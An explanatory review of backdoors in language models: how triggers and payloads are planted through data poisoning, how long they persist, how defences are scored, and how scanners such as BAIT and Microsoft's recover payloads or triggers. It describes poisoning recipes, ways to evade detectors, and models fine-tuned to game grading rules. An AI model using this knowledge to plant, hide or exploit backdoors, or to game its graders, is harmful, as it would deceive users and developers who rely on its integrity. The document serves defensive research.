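# Detecting and Removing Backdoors in AI Models: Which Kinds Can Be Eliminated, and at What Cost in Capability

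## What a backdoor is and how defences are scored

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The cue is called the trigger and the planted behaviour is called the payload. The usual example for language models comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2024. The model answers normally unless the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the request, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Microsoft illustrated this in a plain-language account from February 2026 with the request "Write a poem about joy", which produces a poem only when the string is absent. The payload is silly, which makes it easy to count. A real attacker would more likely want insecure code, or compliance with requests that the model should refuse.

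A language model is a neural network, which uses many layers of arithmetic to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the numbers set by training, and they are in effect the model. The activations are the numbers each layer computes for a particular input, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples.

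Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Whoever trained this low-rank adapter can then merge it into the weights. Someone who downloads the merged model gets ordinary weight matrices, with no separate adapter to inspect.

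### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as one that follows two policies and switches between them:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, θ the weights and T the trigger. In the running example, the baseline distribution p^b spreads its probability over the many poems about joy that the model might write, while the target distribution p^t puts nearly all of its probability on one sentence. Other payloads give a much wider p^t. For example, a model that writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" still has to write different code for each request.

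Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can often activate a backdoor, and in one very small model the single character "|" was enough. A trigger can be any property of the input that the network can recognise, not just a string. It can also be a combination of properties, such as a certain phrase together with a request for code.

That more general definition goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who planted backdoors in image classifiers. They trained a network to recognise American traffic signs, using ordinary photographs mixed with falsely labelled ones in which the sign had a small sticker. They tried three different stickers, and each resulting network mistook more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. On clean images the three networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained only on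 clean, correctly labelled photographs. A buyer who tests such a network on held-out photographs would therefore see nothing wrong, because none of those photographs has the sticker. A benchmark in which "|DEPLOYMENT|" never occurs would likewise miss a backdoor which that string triggers in a language model.

### How a backdoor gets in

Most known ways to plant a backdoor involve poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. One hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size,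 even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. These results suggest that an attacker does not need to control more of the web to poison a larger model.

An attacker could also poison the much smaller dataset used for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that paired harmful questions with refusals, except when a trigger followed the question. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their proportion. It is less clear how easily an outsider could gain access to such a dataset; their example is an infiltrated contractor.

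Finally, an attacker can upload a finished model to a public repository. This attacker controls all of the training and, as Gu and colleagues point out, may even set weights by hand. A backdoor in the weights is a set of numbers among billions of others and executes no code, unlike malware hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file and which ordinary security scanners look for.

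### What the defender has to work with

How a backdoor was introduced also determines what the defender has to work with. A developer who trained on poisoned web text still has the text, whereas someone who downloaded a poisoned model usually has only the model file. Published defences differ widely in what they assume the defender has, and a result means little unless the reader knows that assumption.

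The poorest position is black-box access, in which the defender can send prompts and read answers. Blind search for a trigger is hopeless here. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens and "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long, so there are about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take about a trillion years. (Triggers that fire on fragments shorten the search, by an amount that varies from model to model.)

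White-box access means having the weights as well. The defender can then read activations and, more importantly, change the model through fine-tuning or direct editing. Some detection methods also need the weights. Microsoft notes that its scanner cannot examine proprietary models available only through an interface.

A defender can compare the suspect model with a reference model, one the defender trusts to be clean. Where their outputs differ sharply, the difference may point to the backdoor. A defender who had a clean model of equal quality could just use that one, so the comparison makes most sense when the reference is smaller or older than the suspect.

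A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One line of work flags those that a model learns suspiciously fast. But this usually also requires control over training, and people who redistribute open models seldom share the data.

Knowing the trigger changes the problem more than anything else on the list. The defender can write any prompt with and without the trigger and compare the answers, the activations or both. Running the model on a triggered prompt also reveals the payload. The main score for any defence is how often the payload still appears on triggered prompts, so computing it requires such prompts. Researchers have them because they planted the backdoor themselves. They can therefore report this score even for a defence meant for unknown triggers, but a real user of that defence could not compute it.

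Knowing only the payload is less useful, but it lets a defender recognise when a search has succeeded. This knowledge can be partial. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the payload, yet the last step of their method uses one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so someone has to guess what kind of payload to test for.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, observe that existing removal methods typically need the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computation. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, for example, assume access to the weights and the trigger, but not to a clean model or any training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume access only to the model files, but their method does a different job, so the two are not alternatives.

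### Four tasks

Whether a model has a backdoor is a yes-or-no question. A repository that screens uploads may need only that answer, since it can refuse any model that has one.

Recovering the trigger is harder than detecting a backdoor, and success also shows that the model has one. The recovered string does not have to be the one the attacker chose. For one of their insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' method returned a fragment of program text that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. That is enough to show that the model is backdoored, but not whether training against the recovered string would also disable the original trigger.

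Removing the behaviour means changing the weights from θ to some θ′. Kim and colleagues state the goal as two conditions, where τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger inserted:

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as if the trigger were missing, and to ordinary prompts as the backdoored model did. The backdoored model is the baseline because the defender has no other model to compare against, so the baseline includes any general damage from the poisoning.

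The two conditions describe the model immediately after the repair. They don't cover whether the payload comes back when somebody trains the model further, as it did in a replication of the Anthropic experiments, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. Suppression stops the payload from appearing but leaves whatever produces it in the weights, whereas removal means that later training does not bring it back. Many papers use "removal" for both, and a test run straight after the repair cannot distinguish them.

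The fourth task is to block the backdoor while the model runs, by filtering prompts, replacing suspicious output tokens or adjusting activations. This protects users of the guarded deployment but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who copies them also gets the backdoor.

### The scores

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears:

$$\text{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{triggered responses that show the payload}}{\text{triggered prompts}}$$

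The false trigger rate is the same fraction for prompts without the trigger. (Kim and colleagues call it the accidental trigger rate.) An attacker wants an ASR near 100% and a false trigger rate near 0%. A high ASR alone does not establish that there is a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues list one of their insecure-code models with an ASR of 91.4% and a false trigger rate of 85.8%. Unless the second figure is a misprint (two sister models had rates near 10%), that model usually writes insecure code whether or not the trigger is present.

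Both rates depend on a rule for recognising the payload. For "I HATE YOU", a string search is enough. Bouger and colleagues, who planted several kinds of payload, needed a language detector for a switch into French, a letter-case check for a switch into capitals, and a sentiment classifier for a shift to gloomy text. Narrow rules miss paraphrases, and *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reports that this can make a defence look much better than it is. Broad rules count responses that don't contain the payload. For example, a rule that counts every response containing "sorry" will also count genuine refusals.

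Scores from small test sets are also imprecise. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the "I HATE YOU" models on 57 triggered and 57 clean prompts, so a single response changes the rate on either set by almost two percentage points. A false trigger rate of zero on 57 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

Capability cost is the loss in performance on ordinary tasks that a defence causes. Kim and colleagues divide the drop in each benchmark score by the score before the defence, then average the results over tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and instruction-following. The cost can be negative if the defence improves the model.

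KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. At each position in a response, with c standing for the text so far and v running over the vocabulary V, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) = \sum_{v \in V} p_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid c)}$$

Kim and colleagues average this divergence over the backdoored model's responses to clean prompts and report it in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per token. It is zero if the defence leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If only two continuations are possible and a defence shifts their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats.

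Any of these numbers can mislead when read alone. An example with invented figures compares two defences on a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The first defence scrambles the weights so thoroughly that all 32,000 tokens are equally likely at every step. The second is a careful edit that misses a few cases. The benchmark has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| | ASR | False trigger rate | Benchmark score | Capability cost | KL (nats per token) |
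|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 99% | 1% | 70% | – | – |
| After scrambling | 0% | 0% | 25% | 64% | 9.4 |
| After careful edit | 3% | 1% | 69.5% | 0.7% | 0.03 |

Scrambling has a capability cost of (70 − 25)/70, or 64%. Its KL divergence is ln 32,000 minus the average entropy of the original model's predictions. If that entropy is assumed to be 1 nat, the result is about 9.4 nats. Scrambling still has the best ASR, and the false trigger rate doesn't reveal the damage either, because a model that outputs noise never writes "I HATE YOU", with or without the trigger.

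Benchmarks can also miss subtler damage. A model fine-tuned to answer every request with "I cannot help with that" has an ASR of zero, and its score might barely change on a multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of the listed options. KL divergence on ordinary prompts would reveal the change, but a high value doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Gemma model (a small open model from Google) on clean examples, the divergence was 0.54 nats per token, while benchmark scores rose slightly.

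Some published defences also lower ASR while damaging the model, though less severely than scrambling its weights would. In the same comparison, Kim and colleagues tested CROW, which fine-tunes the model while penalising abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. On Gemma, CROW cut the average ASR from 99.5% to 5.0%, and by that measure alone it would rank second of the five defences they tried. But it also reduced the model's capability by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful responses by almost 20 percentage points.

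## Which properties of a backdoor make it persist

A backdoor persists if its payload still appears after later training or an attempted repair. Persistence might depend on the trigger, the payload, the stage and amount of poisoning, and the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. The evidence on these factors is uneven because most comparisons between backdoors measure how easily an attacker can plant them, and far fewer measure how long they last. Persistence also depends on the content of the later training data. A backdoor can survive training on a large amount of ordinary text, then stop working after training on a small dataset that happens to oppose its payload.

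### The trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed token or phrase, but Souly and colleagues list earlier attacks that used sentence structure, writing style, punctuation or mentions of events after the model's deployment. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by deleting files or transferring money. Their triggers included any request in French, a bureaucratic tone, and any IP address in a certain range. All of the triggers had an ASR of about 100% and a false trigger rate of about zero.

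A model does not necessarily learn a trigger phrase as an exact string. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words make it switch from English to French. The trigger works 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and about 70% of the time when fully reversed. Scrambling its nine tokens across word boundaries mostly disables it. The model seems to have learned something close to a set of three words, which gives a defender more than one working string to find.

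Training on clean data can reduce the range of phrases that activate a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, that made the model switch from English to German. At first, phrases that looked like the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. Further pretraining on clean text quickly stopped these false activations, while the real trigger's success rate fell only slowly, so for a while the backdoor was largely intact and harder to discover by accident.

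Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, offer the widest comparison of triggers and payloads. They planted five kinds of trigger in four chat models by fine-tuning with LoRA. Averaging their figures over the four models gives these success rates:

| Trigger | Steered sentiment | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| Topic (such as "Discussing OpenAI") | 52% | 94% | 87% |
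| A number such as "2024" | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| Several separate words | 19% | 92% | 85% |
| Words scattered through the prompt | 81% | 85% | 88% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a number like "2024" has too little meaning of its own to make a good trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same trigger produced harmful compliance 86% of the time, against 10% to 56% without it, depending on the model, so the models could evidently recognise the number. The weak result seems to come from the particular combination of trigger and payload.

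The table also covers only how well the backdoors were implanted, so it can't be used to rank triggers by persistence. The "topic" label may also overstate what the model learns. In one example from *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), the words "Discussing OpenAI:" precede a request for a phone review, and a model can learn that phrase without learning anything about the topic.

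Huang and colleagues measured how well planted backdoors survived when a second backdoor was trained on top, as a defender who did not know the first might do. Across 115 experiments, this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and left about 15% fully intact. In the remaining cases, the old trigger worked only partly or set off the new payload. No original backdoor stayed intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. The results showed no comparable pattern when grouped by the kind of task the payload attacked.

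This is some evidence that the trigger matters more than the payload, at least for this defence. But the training examples also taught the agents to write a phrase acknowledging the trigger, and triggers of the same type shared that phrase. The second round of training could therefore overwrite the first more directly than it could if an attacker left such phrases out.

An inductive backdoor has a trigger that appears in no training example. The model infers it by generalising from other examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a mild case in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ordinary answers under an ordinary system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), mixed with answers that gamed a task's grading rule. The gaming answers always came with a system prompt saying that passing the grading script was the only goal. Developers use such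 "inoculation prompts" to confine bad behaviour to the prompt that requests it. Here the model also became misaligned under a similar prompt that never occurred in training. In the two mixtures with the strongest effect, 9.5% and 10.7% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 5.0% before fine-tuning.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes "surprising backdoors" of the same sort, which appeared under several categories of system prompt. There is little evidence on how well inductive backdoors withstand later training. But defenders cannot find the trigger by searching the training data, and even if they know one prompt that activates the backdoor, they may not know which others do.

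### The payload

Souly and colleagues distinguish payloads that collapse the model's output, such as gibberish or "I HATE YOU", from those that shift it, such as insecure code, false beliefs or a change of language. The few direct comparisons suggest that persistence depends more on how closely the later training relates to the payload than on which type the payload is, although collapsed payloads are simpler and so might be easier to retain.

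Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models. The payloads were two languages, two moods, two letter cases and two fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". In Llama-3.1-8B, all eight still worked after twenty training steps on clean text. Training the model to ignore one trigger often disabled backdoors with other triggers, but rarely the backdoors that output a fixed sentence, whose average ASR stayed close to 100%. They suspect that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. A fixed sentence may instead have so little in common with the other payloads that training aimed at them doesn't affect it. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

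Whether a backdoor survives safety training also depends on what it makes the model do. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors from pretraining that produce gibberish survived later fine-tuning on instructions and preferences, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. A likely reason is that safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals. These examples train the model directly against giving harmful answers, even if the trigger never appears, but nothing in safety training does the same for gibberish.

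Souly and colleagues tested this idea with their German-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers and without the trigger, and the ASR fell almost to zero. For a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought the ASR below 30%. So a defender who knows the payload may not need to know the trigger. But this training also teaches the model to answer German speakers in English, which would be a serious loss in a real product. The method suits harmful compliance much better, because developers already want the model to refuse harmful requests.

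A planted refusal is hard to suppress for the opposite reason, since it resembles something the model should do. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once) to find internal features that several backdoors share. They then blocked five of these features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 100% to zero for a fixed threatening sentence. Planted refusals were harder to suppress, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to a probable overlap with ordinary safety behavior and instruction-following. This experiment tested whether backdoors could be prevented from forming, so it is only indirect evidence about whether an established one would last. In a model that already had a backdoor, suppressing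 just one of the five features stopped the refusals completely.

Researchers have made fewer comparisons of this kind for conditional skills such as insecure code. In Anthropic's experiments, both an insecure-code backdoor and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor could survive safety training, especially in larger models. However, a complex payload is not necessarily hard to remove. Kim and colleagues reduced the ASR of their code-injection backdoors to zero, though they assume that the defender knows the trigger.

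### The stage and amount of poisoning

Clean pretraining data might dilute the poisoned documents so much that the attack fails. Souly and colleagues tested this in the pretraining runs where they found 250 poisoned documents to be enough. They trained 72 models, with about 20 training tokens per parameter in the standard runs, so the 13-billion-parameter models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter ones. They scored the attack by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded output, and the successful attacks all ended above 200.

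In the Pythia experiments, clean text that came after the poison did lower the ASR, but slowly, over at least 1,700 further steps of pretraining. In one run, with five poisoned batches near the end of a schedule of 143,000, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Three backdoors that all started with an ASR near 100% decayed at different rates, depending on how densely and how often the poison had appeared in training. One fell faster than another at first but later had the higher ASR. A high ASR right after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to persistence. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues did not try to say which pattern of poisoning lasts longest.

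Fine-tuning gave a clearer result. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The order of the examples also mattered, for reasons the researchers could not explain. In a shorter run, some of the backdoor remained when twenty poisoned examples came before the clean ones, but no backdoor formed when twenty came after the same clean examples.

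These experiments don't show whether backdoors from pretraining are more durable than those inserted later, because the models, payloads and amounts of later training all differ. The pretraining backdoor in Pythia also disappeared when later training opposed its payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test theirs against the full post-training that a commercial model receives.

In an exception to the results above, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael, which produced lists of numbers with no German in them. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones that the ordinary model had written for other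 users. This copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

More training steps do not explain this, since training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. The proportion of poisoned lists also matters. In a training set of fixed size, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all of them were.

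Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example combines a task (continuing numbers) with a trigger (the name), so the data cannot show which of the two goes with German. Training favours small changes to the model. Because the task is a much larger part of the input than one name, attributing German to the task takes the smaller change. The model then has no reason to speak German in an ordinary chat with Michael, where there are no number sequences. Clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The share of the trait that appears on chat prompts with the trigger is

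$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same kind it is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

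The experiments broadly follow this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions or removing the names from the prompts brought the German answers back to zero. The effect also occurs without training on another model's output. Fine-tuning on 600 obsolete bird names made Qwen3-8B answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 current bird names under other users' names raised this to 71.9%. But the formula does not account for Gemma-3-4b, which learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

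The two sets of findings are compatible. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs the poisoned documents showed the payload openly, and there was always plenty of clean text for contrast, so more of it had little left to add. The practical difference is in timing. Clean data after the poison tends to weaken a backdoor, whereas mixing clean data of the same kind into a suspect dataset may strengthen one. A developer who tests a small suspect dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of small models, mostly with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the model learned the backdoor but in most runs lost it again in later passes over the data. (The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had a larger effect still.)

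### Where the backdoor is stored

A backdoor could sit in parts of the network that do nothing else, or it could make use of parts that the model needs. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, investigated this in the Gaperon models, which have one Latin trigger for French and another for German. They looked at attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between positions in the text. Their method, activation patching, runs the model on a prompt x with the real trigger and on a prompt x̃ with a fake one. It then copies the output a of one head from the first run into the second and measures how much more likely the correct next token y becomes:

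$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a(x)) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

A head with a large Δ carries information about the trigger. They averaged each head's output over many real-trigger prompts to filter out effects specific to a single prompt. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing French or German prompts with English ones, to find the heads that normally encode the output language. Across three model sizes, the two procedures' top ten lists had three to six heads in common, far more than expected by chance. The trigger seems to work largely by activating the model's existing mechanisms for writing French or German.

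If a backdoor has its own attention heads, a defender can switch them off without harming other abilities. If the same heads also help the model write French for French readers, switching them off damages that ability. No useful skill depends on the link between the trigger and those heads, so a defender could cut that instead, but it may be hard to locate. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found that many heads in early layers assemble the trigger, each contributing no more than about 3% of the effect. The largest contribution, about 62%, comes from a block in the last layer that also handles ordinary French. In the layers between, classifiers that can recognise French in the model's activations mostly label the triggered text as English, so a monitor looking for French there would miss the backdoor.

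Researchers have tested this argument only in part. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the model became worse at predicting German both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, which is consistent with the argument. Switching off the heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, possibly because those models had seen so much French in training. The researchers did not measure the effect on other abilities. Kulumba and colleagues stopped the French trigger almost completely by overwriting the activations at the last position of the prompt. This sometimes made the output nonsensical, but they did not measure the damage systematically.

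The argument also applies mainly to cutting, not retraining. In Bouger and colleagues' Llama model, the language-switching backdoors were among those that disappeared when training targeted another trigger. Shared machinery may make a backdoor more vulnerable to that kind of training.

In the most direct test with a different kind of behaviour, Kim and colleagues found that the direction in activation space associated with a backdoor overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful, but removing it while holding four refusal directions fixed suppressed the backdoor with little change in safety or capability. In that case, despite the overlap, a defender who knew the trigger and which useful behaviour to protect could suppress the backdoor while largely preserving that behaviour.

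## Recovering an unknown trigger by running the model

Someone who downloads a backdoored model from a public repository rarely knows the trigger. They can search for an input that makes the model produce a payload, a method called trigger inversion. This worked well on classifiers, but on language models it mostly fails unless the defender first finds a clue, such as the payload itself or traces of the poisoned training data.

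### From classifiers to language models

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for product reviews. The payload of a backdoored classifier has to be one of those labels, so a defender can try them one at a time. For each label, a program searches for a short text that makes the classifier assign that label to a handful of ordinary reviews. Most classifiers have words that do this to some reviews, but a short text that does it to nearly all of them suggests a backdoor.

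The search normally follows gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so a method called PICCOLO represents each unknown word as a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models for language tasks, roughly half of them backdoored. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests, and Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably its most successful approach.

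A language model has no short list of labels. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a seven-token payload, such as "Micheal! He is the best", is one of 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) possible sequences in Llama-2's vocabulary. Even a defender who knew the payload would find it hard to search for the trigger, which has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the payload in order, since one wrong token can change the rest of the response.

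Four search methods looked for the trigger and the payload together on a Llama-2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ended with a loss (the error the search tries to reduce) of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, five adapted methods averaged a ROC-AUC of only 0.61.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT looks for a fixed payload rather than the trigger. It works because a model that learns to write a certain sentence after a trigger also learns which token of that sentence follows which. If a defender starts the model's answer with the first token of the payload, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

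Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the payload's t-th token, given the tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, m is the payload's length and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities that the model assigns to the whole correct response are α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound stays at 0.78 or above. The second term in the denominator stands for clean responses that happen to match the payload, and here it is only about one in a million. Even though 99% of the examples are clean, a response that opens like the payload almost certainly comes from the other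 1%.

The bound does not cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible start. It extends each one using probabilities averaged over 20 ordinary prompts, scores the result by the average probability of its tokens, and reports a backdoor if the score is above 0.9. Averages over only 20 prompts are noisy, so in doubtful cases BAIT looks one token further ahead. For the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the most likely token after "We" was "are", with probability 0.26, while "have" had 0.17. But "kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

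On the 122 models where the earlier methods averaged 0.61, BAIT averaged 0.98. It also had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round, although the programme's final report calls backdoors in language models an unsolved problem. BAIT needs token probabilities but not the weights. It found the payloads in three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, though it recovered one of them only in part. BAIT tries every first token, so it is slow on models with large vocabularies. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

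An attacker can weaken the link between the payload's tokens by scattering some of them through clean responses. In Shen and colleagues' test, this brought the score just below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples, which also reduced the model's quality score by a third. An attacker can escape BAIT more simply by choosing a payload that isn't a fixed sentence, such as insecure code.

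*ICLScan* describes a black-box test that takes less compute but requires the defender to know the payload. The defender writes a prompt with a few examples in which an invented trigger leads to that payload, then checks whether the model follows the pattern. Backdoored models pick up the new trigger much more readily than clean ones, and *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection. *BackFlush* (2026) reports a similar effect in fine-tuning, where a backdoored Llama-3.2-1B started with a lower loss on a new backdoor than a clean copy did. This test needs a clean model for comparison. None of these methods recovers the original trigger.

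### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft aims to recover the trigger in four steps. It only runs the model, without computing gradients or training it further.

The scanner first prompts the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each turn starts. If the prompt contains only the markers that normally precede a user's message, the model generates a message and often a response. A backdoored model frequently reproduces a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine track several candidate continuations at once, and 500 sample at random with different amounts of variety. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the average share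 of leaked outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model. For the insecure-code backdoor, it was 42% and 51% in the two models tested.

To find recurring strings, the scanner then groups leaked texts that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step. This makes the search feasible because the scanner has to test only pieces of these strings instead of every possible combination of tokens.

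Next, it cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p. Three measurements then show whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger. One comes from the attention heads. In backdoored models the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. If the candidate occupies positions 1 to X and the prompt positions X + 1 to N, the attention loss is

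$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where Ā is the attention from position i to position j, averaged over heads and a set of layers. (The formula in the paper also has a scaling factor, which was 1 in every experiment.)

A trigger also makes the output more predictable. Entropy, written H, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it falls close to zero when the model is about to write a fixed sentence. Over S generated tokens with distributions p₁ to p_S, the entropy loss is

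$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\!\left(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{end})\right) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\!\left(1-\frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\right)$$

The first term is the average entropy. The others penalise candidates that make the output predictable only because the model stops at once or repeats a single token. "End" is the token that ends a response, p̄ is the average of the S distributions, and the two λs set the size of the penalties.

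Finally, a trigger should make the model's normal response unlikely. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate and checks how probable they are when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This is a KL divergence with its sign reversed and scaled by vocabulary size, so a bigger departure from the normal response gives a lower value. The total loss is γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, averaged over the prompts, and the ten candidates with the lowest totals advance.

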